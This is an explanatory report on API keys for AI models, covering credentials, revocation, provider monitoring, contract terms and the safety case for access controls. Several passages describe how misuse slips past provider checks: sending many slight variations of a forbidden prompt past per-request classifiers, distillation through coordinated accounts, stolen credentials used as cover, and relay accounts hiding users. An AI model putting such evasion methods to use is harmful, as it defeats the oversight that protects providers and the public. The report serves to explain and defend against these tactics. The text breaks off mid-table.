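# API keys and the control of access to AI models by downstream developers

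## How an API key gives access to a model

Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on their own servers and sell other firms access to them. The buyer's software sends requests over the internet to an application programming interface (API), and the provider returns the model's answers. The buyer does not receive a copy of the model. Many chatbots, coding tools and search products work this way. The firms that build them are called downstream developers, and the people who use them are called end users. End users usually have no contract with the provider.

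Every request must carry a credential, usually an API key, which is a secret string that the provider uses to identify the account to charge and hold responsible. Providers generally allow only authorised people to use a key, forbid the developer to resell access or use it to build a rival model, and reserve the right to cut off access. Supporters regard these conditions as a defence against misuse and copying, while critics see them as a way to protect the provider's market. How well the conditions can serve either purpose depends partly on what a key is and what a provider can learn from the requests made with it.

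### The path of one request

Suppose a small firm runs a website that answers tenants' questions about their leases. When a tenant submits a question, the browser sends it to the firm's server without any key. The server adds the firm's standing instructions for the model, such as to discuss only housing, and specifies which model to use. It then attaches the key, which it reads from its settings or from a secrets manager, a program for storing passwords and keys. In sample code that Stanford University gives its researchers, one line at the top of the request contains the word "Authorization", then "Bearer", then the key.

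The firm routes requests through its own server because anyone who uses a webpage can read a key in that page's code, as Anthropic's *Authentication* guide warns. Anthropic's API refuses requests that come straight from a browser unless the developer adds a special header whose name includes the word "dangerous".

The provider's API first checks the key. If the key has expired or been deleted, the API returns an error. If the key is valid, the model runs and the provider records the usage. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, the company counts usage towards a particular organisation and project, and sends each answer with a unique request number and the amount left in the customer's allowance. Providers measure usage in tokens, which are fragments of text about the length of a short word, and set separate prices for the tokens they receive and the tokens they generate. Generated tokens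 usually cost more because they take more computing.

OpenAI also keeps an abuse-monitoring log by default for up to 30 days, which may contain the prompt, the response and the results of its automated classifiers. It then sends the response to the firm's server, which may keep its own log, and the server sends it to the tenant's screen. The tenant has not seen the key and may not know which company's model wrote the response.

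Real chains are often longer. Stanford, for example, runs a gateway between its staff and several providers. The gateway issues its own keys and bills each key's usage to a university account. The university logs everything that passes through the gateway, and Stanford's *AI API Gateway FAQs* state that staff cannot opt out of the logging. Companies sell similar gateway services to the public.

AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions, make it harder to keep the key in one place. If a user pastes a key into the conversation, copies can end up in the chat history, the logs and the agent's memory. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in which the agent's code has only the name of a connection, and separate software adds the key as the request leaves. All 16 of their checks gave the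 intended result. A request to the code-hosting site GitHub succeeded although the key appeared nowhere that the agent's code looked. The team works for Corvic AI, which makes the tested product, and describes the study as small and not a certification. One connection failed because the software put the key in the wrong part of the request.

### Whoever holds the string

An API key is a bearer credential. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for sending such credentials, defines a bearer token as a token that any possessor can use in the same ways as any other. The holder does not have to prove anything further. A concert ticket with no name on it works the same way. The provider's server compares the key with its records and, if it finds a match, treats the request as the account holder's. At this step, the server cannot distinguish the account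 holder from a former employee or a thief who has a copy of the key.

Other credentials tie access more closely to a person, a moment or a machine.

| Credential | What the caller presents | How long it works | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal login | A password, often with a second check such as a code on a phone | Until the owner changes it | The account itself, including the power to make new keys if the owner has it |
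| API key | One fixed string | Until it expires or someone disables it | Requests at the account's expense |
| Short-lived access token | A temporary string | Often an hour or less | The same requests, until the token runs out |
| Cloud identity | A signed statement from a cloud company about which program is running | Minutes or hours, with automatic renewal | New access tokens, for as long as the thief controls the program |

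An API key gives less access than a login, but how much less depends on the key. Bubble, which makes tools for building apps without code, tells its users that someone who steals their OpenAI key can make API calls but cannot log in to the account. At Anthropic, however, a key that is not tied to one section of the account can also work with the interface for managing the organisation.

With cloud identity, a program doesn't need a stored key. A program running at Amazon, Google or Microsoft can already obtain a signed statement of what it is. It sends this statement to the AI provider, which checks the signature, compares the details with rules the customer has set, and returns a short-lived access token. For example, OpenAI lets a customer require that the request come from the main branch of a named code repository. It issues a token only if exactly one rule matches in full. In the example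 code for Oracle's *Generative AI IAM-Based Authentication*, the API key field is set to "not-used".

These arrangements shorten the time a stolen credential remains usable, but the temporary token is usually still a bearer credential, meaning anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. OpenAI offers a stricter version that requires the program to present a certificate along with the token. Anthropic warns that if the process for obtaining tokens relies on a permanent cloud password, a thief can steal that password and generate tokens at will.

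### Scoping, caps, rotation and revocation

A developer can limit what a key does. Anthropic lets customers restrict a key to one workspace within their account, and Stanford's gateway restricts each key to the models its owner requested. Customers can also limit the network addresses from which a key works, which is one of the few settings that makes a leaked key useless to an outsider. Anthropic's newer keys belong to a user or a service account (an identity for a program) and stop working when the organisation removes that identity. Its older workspace keys belong to nobody, so they keep working after the employee who made them leaves.

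Rate limits cap the speed of use. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and its *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* specifies that the limits apply to the whole organisation, so a customer cannot get round them by making more keys. The allowance refills continuously rather than resetting on the hour. Spending caps limit the monthly bill. Anthropic sets a cap for each of its standard tiers, and customers can add their own. Stanford's gateway disables a key once it has used up its budget. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, these limits are meant to prevent accidental overspending and share capacity fairly. They also limit the charges a thief can run up, although they were not designed to detect theft.

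Rotating a key means replacing it in case someone has copied it. The developer creates a new key, installs it wherever the software reads the old one, confirms that requests succeed, and only then deletes the old key. Setting an expiry date forces the developer to replace the key before it stops working. Anthropic offers key lifetimes of three hours or more, as well as "never" for customers who prefer to rotate keys themselves.

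Revocation disables a key or an account so that the provider refuses its requests. Anthropic's customers can disable a key and later restore it, but deletion is permanent. OpenAI's revocations take effect within a few seconds. Providers can also cut off access themselves, and on a larger scale. OpenAI classifies requests to its GPT-5 models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds first gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to those models. Revocation can be fast, but someone has to notice the problem first, and that depends on what the provider can see.

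### What the provider sees, and whom it does not

The provider holds its customer's account details and billing information, and OpenAI also records each project key's owner, creation date and last use. The provider receives the network address each request comes from. In the lease example, this is the address of the firm's server, which does not pass on the tenant's address. While the request is running, the provider's systems also have the full text of the prompt and the answer.

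The provider doesn't know who the tenant is unless the prompt happens to contain a name. If one tenant in a thousand tries to misuse the model, that tenant's requests arrive under the same key as everyone else's, and the provider's crudest remedy is to block the firm.

OpenAI and Anthropic both provide ways to tell a developer's end users apart, and both leave their use largely to the developer. OpenAI accepts a "safety identifier" with each request, a code that stays the same for each end user and that the developer should scramble to hide the person's identity. OpenAI can then block that code without blocking the developer's other customers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the identifier but does not require it, and allows a session code for visitors who have not logged in. A blocked person who opens a second account with the developer gets a new code unless the developer has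 a way to prevent this.

Anthropic lets developers register a profile for each customer, with fields for country, type of entity and scrambled versions of the name and email address. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* describes a setting that distinguishes an individual using the developer's product from a company to which the developer resells access, so the system allows for authorised reselling. Every field for the customer's details is optional, and Anthropic's *User Profiles* reference notes that Anthropic does not verify what the developer enters. Anthropic can therefore learn about a careful developer's customers from these profiles, but a dishonest developer can leave the fields blank or enter false details.

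Gateways also make it harder for a provider to tell who is using its model. OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to many providers, asks its customers to send an identifier for each end user. If a customer sends none, all of that customer's requests share one identity at the provider, and a block that one person triggers can affect the whole account.

### What zero retention takes away

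Many business customers do not want a provider to keep their text. Under a zero-retention arrangement, the provider discards the prompt and the answer after processing them. It still runs automated checks on each request and keeps account and billing records, and Anthropic also keeps the verdicts of its safety classifiers. If a suspicion arises a week later, the provider can see that an account sent many requests on a particular day, and perhaps that a classifier flagged some of them, but it generally cannot read them.

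Zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic may keep material for up to two years if its automated systems flag it, according to the company's *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. It may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, with written notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Checking each request alone can miss an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, because each variation may look harmless. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for requiring customers who want its most capable models, since 9 June 2026, to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Stolen credentials are another reason. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports cases in which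 attackers used business customers' credentials, and says these are hard to detect without watching traffic for unusual behaviour. A bearer credential works for anyone who holds it, so the pattern of use is most of what can distinguish a thief from the customer.

Banks, hospitals and law firms found the 30-day rule hard to accept, and both companies have since looked for a compromise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that keeps the text on storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Software looks for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's version keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer's staff for review. These designs make it possible again to examine requests over time,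 without giving the provider's employees the text. They also shift part of the investigation to the customer, which works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's key but much less well when the customer is the one misbehaving.

### Stolen use, copied abilities and stolen weights

A wrongdoer might be after any of three things, and a key is worth something different for each.

The simplest misuse of a stolen API key is using the model at someone else's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. The thief needs only a working key to send requests. The provider answers them and bills the victim, who also gets the blame for whatever the thief asked.

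Copying a model's abilities takes more work. The copier collects a large number of the model's answers and trains another model on them, a technique called distillation. A stolen key can provide those answers through the API, but a paying customer with a valid account can collect them too, and the requests may look much like ordinary use.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the provider. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and an API key does not give access to them because the API has no request that returns them. To get all the weights, a thief would have to break into the systems where the provider keeps them or get help from an insider.

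"Model theft" is a common name for both copying a model's abilities and stealing its weights, but the provider's options afterwards differ. Revoking a stolen key ends its use within seconds. Revoking a copier's key stops them from collecting more answers to train a new model, but they keep the answers they already have, and the new model continues to work. Revoking a key does nothing against someone who has the weights, because they no longer need to send the provider any requests.

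## What the contracts say about keys, copied products, ownership and revocation

A working key gets a request answered, but a contract determines whether the customer had the right to send the request or give the key to someone else. Most developers accept the provider's standard contract with a click or by using the service. Larger buyers may also sign an order form, which can override parts of the standard contract.

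Providers revise these contracts often. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI and the maker of the Grok models, are dated 27 October 2026. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of Stability AI, known for image and audio models, took effect on 30 September, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 23 March. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic can generally change the terms on 30 days' notice.

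The OpenAI clauses compared here come from the May 2025 edition of its agreement. The current edition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' terms. An edition for US government buyers, approved on 30 April 2026, has the same wording as the May 2025 edition on keys, resale, rival models and ownership, which suggests that OpenAI has kept those clauses. Meta sells access to its models through a Model API that it launched as a limited preview. ConductAtlas compared the 8 July and 5 August 2026 versions of Meta's terms and logged a further change in September.

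| Provider | Keys | Rival models and products | Passing access on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No buying, selling or transferring | No competing models developed from outputs | No reselling or leasing of accounts; the customer's own applications are allowed |
| Anthropic | No separate rule on transfer; the customer answers for all activity under its account | No competing products, services or models; no duplicating the services | No reselling without approval; the customer's own products are allowed |
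| Google | No rule in the Gemini terms; Google's general API terms also apply | No competing models; no replicating any component of the services | The customer's own applications, in supported regions and for adults |
| SpaceXSI | Only for people acting on the customer's behalf | No training of any AI system on outputs, unless an order form allows it | End users get access only inside the customer's product |
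| Meta | No sharing without written permission | No competing models trained on outputs | Only to end users of the customer's product; no resale through gateways |
| Stability AI | No buying, selling or transferring | No model or system that competes with its own or aims to replicate them | Only as an integrated component of the customer's product |

### Keys and the people who may hold them

OpenAI forbids customers to "buy, sell, or transfer API keys from, to, or with a third party", and Stability AI uses almost the same words. A separate clause in OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to share account credentials between several users. OpenAI's supplementary *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, prevail over the main agreement if the two conflict. They contain no clause on keys, but they oblige customers and their end users to follow the API's documentation, so technical instructions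 on a help page can become contractual duties.

SpaceXSI lets a customer give access to its employees, agents, independent contractors and consultants, but only if they use the service "solely on Customer's behalf". A contractor may use their credentials to repair the customer's product, but not to work on a project of their own. The customer must make its users keep their credentials strictly confidential. It must also report a loss immediately and accept full liability for what these people do.

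Meta's rule, as written, is stricter. Its May 2026 terms forbade customers to share a key with any third party without written permission, according to ConductAtlas' *No sharing of Meta Model API keys*. The July and August versions have a similar ban but exempt end users who reach the model through the customer's product. ConductAtlas logs the September change as a new ban on both sharing keys and reselling access through model aggregators and API gateways. Since the May terms already banned sharing, the new part is probably the explicit mention of aggregators and gateways. Meta also requires customers to delete all their keys immediately when their access ends (ConductAtlas, 2026). The section on keys does not apply to customers who reach Meta's models through a hosting platform, because the platform controls and bills that access under its own agreement.

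Companies outside AI also have rules of this kind. ConductAtlas counts a similar clause at 265 of the 352 platforms it lists, but that count includes password rules at companies such as Dropbox and Tinder.

### How confidentiality creates a need-to-know rule

Anthropic's commercial terms do not expressly ban transferring a key, but their general confidentiality clause may still limit who can see one. The clause defines confidential information as anything that a party labels confidential or that the other party would reasonably understand to be confidential. An API key seems to fit that description. Perplexity, an AI search company that also sells API access, explicitly calls each key its own confidential information.

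If a key is the provider's confidential information, the customer may use it only to exercise its rights under the contract and may disclose it only to certain groups of people. Anthropic allows disclosure to employees, agents and advisers, and OpenAI allows it to affiliates, employees, contractors and agents. SpaceXSI's longer list includes directors, consultants and genuine potential buyers of the company. Anyone who receives the key must also need to know it and owe a duty of confidentiality at least as strict as the customer's own.

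"Authorised personnel" is therefore a smaller group than the customer's staff. In the lease-advice firm from the previous section, the engineer who maintains the server needs the key, but the sales director does not. The firm is responsible if either of them discloses the key.

This reading is weaker for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI, whose contracts do not mention keys in their definitions of confidential information. A customer could argue that a key to its own account is its own secret, in which case the confidentiality clause would mainly restrict the provider. Perplexity's wording rules out that argument. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms*, which govern a different API for managing advertising campaigns, are more explicit and require customers to keep keys "secure and confidential" and to get permission before sharing them.

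SpaceXSI's definition is unusually broad in another respect. Besides the company's technology and prices, it covers "performance information relating to the Services". A customer that published its own test results for a Grok model could be in breach, unless an exception applied, such as the one for information that is already public.

The contracts also differ in how much a party can owe for disclosing a secret. Anthropic limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for the duty to cover certain third-party claims. OpenAI has a similar limit on the amount, but it allows claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, if the customer breaks the confidentiality clause or the restrictions on use. It lifts the limit for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which could cover the deliberate sale of a key. SpaceXSI lifts its limit for any breach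 of confidentiality.

### Rival models and rival products

A competing-use clause bars customers from using the service or its outputs to build something that competes with the provider. All six providers in the table restrict the training of other models, but the restrictions differ in scope.

OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. It exempts models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as the customer does not distribute or sell them, and customised versions of OpenAI's own models made through its paid services. Google forbids the use of its services to develop competing models. Meta's clause, as ConductAtlas records it, expressly forbids distillation and also forbids systematically collecting outputs to build training data for a rival. Stability AI adds that customers may not use outputs from other companies' models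 offered through its service to train a competitor to Stability AI or to the company that made the model.

SpaceXSI's clause bars customers from training any AI system on outputs, whether or not the system competes with SpaceXSI's, unless an order form permits it. Suppose the lease-advice firm trains a small model to sort tenants' questions by topic, using answers from the provider's model. OpenAI's exception allows this if the firm keeps the small model to itself. The clauses of Google, Meta and Stability AI probably allow it too, since a tool for sorting lease questions does not compete with their models. The firm would, however, breach SpaceXSI's standard terms.

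Anthropic's clause is the broadest in another respect, because it covers products as well as models. A customer may not use the services "to build a competing product or service", and training competing models is one of the examples given. The terms do not define "competing", and they also permit customers to use the models to power products for their own users. An accounting tool is presumably allowed, but a general assistant similar to Claude may not be. On a literal reading, a product that was allowed at launch could become a competing one if Anthropic later entered the same market.

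Separate clauses cover reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions from the outside. OpenAI's definition includes "model extraction or stealing attacks", so it covers attempts to recover the model itself as well as its source code. Google forbids customers to extract the underlying data or models, and gives the model's parameter weights as an example.

### Copied interfaces

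None of the restrictions in the six large providers' contracts expressly forbids customers from copying a user interface (the screens, buttons and layout that a person sees). Six contracts are too few to show whether such a clause is common among smaller providers.

A practical reason for the omission is that an API supplies no screens to copy, and someone could imitate the look of ChatGPT from a web browser without a key.

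Two clauses could still indirectly prohibit copying an interface. Google's comes closest, forbidding customers to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the Services". The services include Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, and its screens could count as a component. Anthropic forbids customers to "duplicate the Services", which it defines to include related tools and documentation. Both clauses seem meant mainly to protect the technology, and neither specifies how similar two products must be for one to count as a copy of the other.

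### Access inside a product

The rules on resale matter more to most developers, because nearly every product built on an API passes some of the model's abilities on to other people. The contracts have to distinguish a product that uses a model from a business that only sells access to it.

Stability AI's wording is the clearest. A customer may not make the API available to any third party, but may let its end users use functions that the API provides "as an integrated component" of its own product. SpaceXSI similarly allows end users access only as part of a "Bundled Service", an integration between SpaceXSI's services and the customer's own product. These end users may build further integrations for their own users, so SpaceXSI permits a chain of several companies as long as access is always through a product.

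OpenAI's agreement lets customers offer applications to end users, but not resell or lease access to their accounts. OpenAI does use authorised resellers, and the agreement refers to customers who buy through them. Anthropic also allows resale with express approval.

The lease-advice website passes these tests easily. A service that forwards any prompt to the model and returns the answer unchanged would fail Stability AI's test and probably SpaceXSI's. Many products fall between these two because they add only a little of their own, such as a chat window with a few saved prompts. The contracts set no minimum for what the customer must add, so the provider has considerable discretion.

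Google has a special rule for answers that draw on its search engine. A developer may display these answers only in an application the developer owns and operates, and may not resell them or use them to train models. If a developer builds a chatbot and transfers ownership to another company, the new owner would need its own right to use the search feature.

Providers rely on customers to pass the rules down to end users. SpaceXSI requires customers to have enforceable terms with their users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own terms do. Meta requires customers to hold end users to Meta's terms, and makes customers responsible if those users break them.

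### Who owns the model and the answers

The customer gets a limited right to use the service, and the provider keeps the model, the software and the intellectual property in them. OpenAI states that "no ownership rights are transferred", and SpaceXSI, Stability AI and Anthropic reserve their rights in similar ways. The customer therefore has no claim to the model when access ends.

The customer usually owns the outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXSI and Stability AI each assign to the customer whatever rights they have in them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability AI add "if any", which leaves open whether such rights exist. Anthropic and Stability AI also make the assignment depend on the customer's compliance with the terms, so a breach could put ownership in question. Google promises not to claim ownership of what its models generate, and Meta's terms give the customer ownership as between the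 two parties. Ownership is not exclusive in practice, because a model may give another customer the same answer.

Customers who own a model's answers are still bound by the competing-use clause. They may publish the answers or sell them in a book, but they break the contract if they train a rival model on them. The restriction comes from the customer's promise, not from any property right the provider keeps in the text.

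Some providers reserve the right to train on their customers' material but forbid customers to train competing models on the providers' material. Under the August terms that ConductAtlas compared, Meta may train its models on inputs and outputs from its discounted models, but not from its standard ones. Google uses content from its unpaid service to develop its products, unless the developer is in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It does not use paid customers' prompts and responses for this purpose. Stability AI lets customers opt out of training. OpenAI trains on customer content only if the customer explicitly agrees, and Anthropic's commercial terms rule that out.

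### Suspension and termination

Suspension stops the customer's access but leaves the contract in force, while termination ends the contract. A developer's product fails on the first day in either case, but the later consequences differ. A suspended customer may regain access by fixing the problem. During the suspension, SpaceXSI continues to charge its fees, and it may require the customer to reimburse its costs before it restores the service. After termination, OpenAI normally deletes the customer's content within 30 days. Any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment falls due at once, unless the customer ended the agreement because of OpenAI's breach.

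| Provider | Grounds for suspension | Warning and chance to fix the problem | Termination by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal requirement, breach of the agreement or policies, security emergency, unpaid fees | Reasonable efforts to warn the customer, but no warning where necessary | For a material breach that the customer does not fix within 30 days of notice, or for insolvency or closure |
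| Anthropic | Risk to the service, breach by the customer or its users, legal bar, materially higher costs, loss of a supplier, unpaid fees | Reasonable efforts to give written notice; access resumes after a fix where one is possible | For any reason on 30 days' notice; at once if the law forbids the service |
| SpaceXSI | Material breach, fraud or misuse, threat to the service or other customers, fees 15 days overdue | At least two business days to fix a problem, except in urgent, illegal or repeated cases | For any reason on 30 days' notice |
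| Stability AI | Any, but particularly a suspected breach or legal requirement | No advance notice; the customer may appeal afterwards | The same as for suspension |

OpenAI gives customers 30 days to fix a breach before termination, but it can suspend access on the day it finds the breach. It promises reasonable efforts to keep a suspension for a security emergency narrow, and to restore access promptly once it has verified a fix. This wording is from May 2025, but ConductAtlas' automated summary of the 2026 agreement describes three similar grounds for suspension: legal requirement, violation of the agreement or policies, and the prevention of harm.

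Of these four contracts, only SpaceXSI's sets a fixed minimum period before suspension, which is two business days, and the company may be able to avoid it. If it reasonably believes that someone has broken the usage rules, another clause lets it block particular inputs or outputs, or take "any other remedial action it deems appropriate", without prior notice. The contract leaves unclear whether that includes suspending the whole account.

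Anthropic can suspend a customer who has done nothing wrong, for example if serving that customer would materially increase Anthropic's costs or if a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs. It can also suspend a customer for a violation by any one of the customer's users. OpenAI's agreement includes a milder step for individual end-user accounts. OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend an account, and may do so itself if the customer does not act promptly.

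OpenAI's contract for US government buyers protects them better against losing access than its terms for other customers do. OpenAI may suspend access only if the law requires it or a security emergency makes it necessary, and only for as long as reasonably necessary, so an ordinary breach is not a ground for suspension. It must also continue to provide the service while the two sides resolve a dispute. The contract refers to federal rules on contract disputes, which account for at least part of the difference. The ban on transferring keys is the same as for other customers.

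### A chatbot, a contractor and a client

Suppose a firm builds a general chatbot on a provider's API and sells it under its own brand. The firm gives its API key to a freelance programmer who maintains the server. Later it gives the same key to a client that wants to call the model directly from its own software. For Stability AI, suppose the chatbot uses the API to generate pictures.

| Provider | Selling the chatbot | Giving the key to the contractor | Giving the key to the client |
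|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed | Doubtful; separate access for the contractor is safer | Forbidden |
| Anthropic | Doubtful without approval | Probably allowed, under a duty of confidentiality | Forbidden as resale without approval; probably also a breach of confidentiality |
| Google | Allowed, if the chatbot is for adults | No rule in the Gemini terms | No rule in the Gemini terms |
| SpaceXSI | Allowed | Allowed, for the firm's work only | Forbidden |
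| Meta | Allowed | Needs written permission | Needs written permission |
| Stability AI | Allowed, if the pictures are one part of the product | Apparently forbidden | Forbidden |

Most of the contracts allow the chatbot because they restrict the training of competing models, which the firm has not done. Anthropic's is the exception, because a general chatbot could plausibly count as a "competing product". The clause mentions express approval, but its grammar leaves unclear whether approval can excuse any competing product or only resale. A cautious firm would ask Anthropic before building anything. Google bars developers from using its API in a service that people under 18 are likely to use, and a general chatbot would probably attract some of them unless the firm took steps to keep them out.

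It is less clear whether a contractor may use the firm's key. SpaceXSI includes independent contractors among the people a customer may authorise. OpenAI's confidentiality clause also mentions contractors, but a freelancer might still be a "third party" under the ban on transferring keys. OpenAI's agreement treats consultants whom the customer authorises as end users, so the firm can avoid the problem by giving the contractor a separate login. Anthropic's terms do not mention contractors, though someone who works under the firm's instructions may count as its agent. Stability AI makes no exception for contractors, and also forbids customers to make their accounts available to others. Meta's ban has no exception either, so the firm should get written permission or ask whether it can add the contractor as a user of its managed account.

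The client is a clearer case because it would use the key for its own business. It is not acting on the firm's behalf, as SpaceXSI requires, and it does not need the key to help the firm exercise its rights. OpenAI and Stability AI forbid the transfer whether or not the client pays. Under Anthropic's terms, a paid transfer looks like resale, while a free loan would have to fall under the less certain confidentiality rule. Google's Gemini terms have no clause on either transfer, so the answer depends on Google's general API terms.

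The firm can lawfully keep the key on its own server and let the client use the chatbot, or the client can open its own account with the provider. If the firm has already handed over the key, it should revoke that key and issue a new one for its own server. That would probably count as fixing the breach under OpenAI's 30-day rule, and under SpaceXSI's two-day rule if the firm acted in time. Stability AI could end the firm's access without waiting. Even after revoking the key, the firm remains responsible for the client's earlier requests.

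## The case that these controls prevent misuse and copying

When a firm lends its API key to a client, it remains responsible for the client's requests, but the provider no longer knows who is sending them. Providers treat this as a safety problem as well as a breach of contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, together with what they publish about misuse, imply that a provider can stop misuse only if it can trace it to somebody. Since the provider can trace misuse only to an account, the argument goes, it will identify the wrong person if someone else is using the account's key.

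### Tracing misuse to an account

Tracing matters partly because some harmful requests look harmless, so the provider can't rely on refusing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several such cases. One user was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers, and asked Claude for help with price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Each request looked mundane. In another case, a studio based in China ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

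Biology raises the same difficulty, since work on a toxin can lead to a painkiller or a weapon. Two researchers used Claude for toxin projects, and Anthropic's safety classifier let most of their requests through. The company had built the classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work. It wants information about the account and the institution behind it, and a record of past requests.

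Individual requests can also look innocent when they are part of an effort to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis. The purpose becomes clear only when variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

An account lets a provider link a customer's requests and ban the account for misuse. For a study of hackers' methods, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The link is weaker when a key changes hands, and Anthropic lists the resulting "cover" as one benefit of a stolen credential to a thief. Sharing an account also weakens the link. One account that drafted a grant application for poxvirus research turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers,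 so the provider could learn little about any one of them from its history.

Anthropic describes its published cases as notable rather than typical. They show that a provider sometimes needs an account's history to recognise misuse, but not how often.

### Fewer holders and a responsible customer

The rule that only authorised personnel may hold a key follows fairly directly from this argument. With fewer holders, fewer people can leak the key and fewer need to be questioned if someone misuses it. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes special-access programmes that limit the number of users. If a customer exceeds the limit, its assigned workspaces lose access until the number falls back within it.

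OpenAI's *Business terms* also make the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its end users do. This puts the duty on the party best able to investigate. If harmful requests arrive at night from the lease-advice firm's key, OpenAI knows only which account to contact, but the firm can find out which of its programs was running, who maintains it and whether anyone copied the key.

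Holding a customer responsible for the use of its key gives it a reason to be careful, but does not identify someone who steals the key. The customer may learn that the requests did not come from its own server and still not know who sent them.

### Interfaces that imitate the provider's own

Although the six contracts do not expressly forbid copying a user interface, there are safety reasons for such a limit. They vary in strength.

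A copy may lack protections that the provider built into its own app. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* notes that the safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex, its coding tool. Codex can run code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that limits the damage from mistakes. A developer who builds a lookalike on the API gets the API's checks but has to supply the sandbox. For security work, OpenAI also advises such developers to check each sensitive action before it runs, pause risky ones for human approval and keep logs. A user who recognises the interface may assume that the copy has all these protections.

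However, a careful developer could build better safeguards than OpenAI's. An app's resemblance to Codex matters mainly because it may lead users to trust the app more than they should, since a carelessly built app would be just as unsafe if it looked nothing like Codex.

Criminals already exploit that trust. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to "Claude", sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials. Others distributed malware disguised as Claude Code, the company's coding tool. A contract clause would hardly have deterred either, since someone can imitate a product to steal from its users without being the provider's customer. Such a clause would do more against a paying developer with a misleading product, because the provider could revoke that developer's key.

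A copied interface can also disguise resale. If a website reproduces the provider's chat window and forwards every prompt unchanged, its visitors get much the same service without passing the provider's checks. They may include people banned by the provider or living in countries it does not serve. The harm comes from the missing checks, which the rules on resale already cover. The similar appearance is at most a sign that the product adds nothing of its own.

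### Hosted access and released weights

Because the provider keeps ownership of the model and runs it on its own servers, it can add a safeguard for everyone at once, restrict one customer or withdraw the model after release. When OpenAI found a fault in its identity checks for one of its cybersecurity programmes, it removed access from the affected individuals and invited them to apply again.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a larger withdrawal. The company made an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, unavailable because of US export controls, and later restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic didn't have to recover any copies because customers had none. The episode also shows that a government can use the provider's control for its own ends, even if no one has found a customer doing harm.

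A company that publishes its model's weights gives up the control that API keys provide. It can delete the files from its website, but not from the machines of people who have already downloaded them. Those people can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, the company can warn the public and release a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

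The safety argument against unauthorised distillation is also about loss of control. Anthropic argues that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that if the copier publishes the weights, the abilities spread beyond any single government's control. Anthropic later found in its own research that a copy can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers used to train it contain little about those subjects.

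The argument's strength depends on how much of a model's ability a copier can extract through an API. The usual competing-use clause is also an imprecise safety measure, because it forbids rival models regardless of how good their safeguards are.

Even for hosted models, revoking access works only if the person the provider cuts off stays out. Anthropic banned one platform for serving virologists in unsupported regions, and it was back within days.

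### Stronger models for verified customers

A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software is useful both to the hospital's security team and to anyone who wants to attack the hospital. Answering every request to find such flaws would help attackers, but refusing them all would leave the security team without that help. Providers can address this with access tiers, which offer the strongest abilities, or fewer refusals, only to customers they have checked.

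OpenAI used a simple version of these controls in December 2024, when it invited safety researchers to try models before their release. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited the researchers to safety research and prohibited them from sharing their access rights or distilling the models. In April 2025 the company began to verify organisations that wanted its most advanced models. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) reported that the stated aim was to reduce unsafe use. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) quotes the analyst Avivah Litan on a weakness of the scheme, that it verified organisations and not individual users.

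The checks have since become more thorough. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its registered name and address, a tax or registration number and official documents. Individuals need a government photo ID and sometimes a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to accumulate verified accounts.

OpenAI has a separate programme for security work, Daybreak, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. It launched in May 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the Blue and Red tiers to 10 August.

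| Level | Who can have it | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | General models with their usual refusals |
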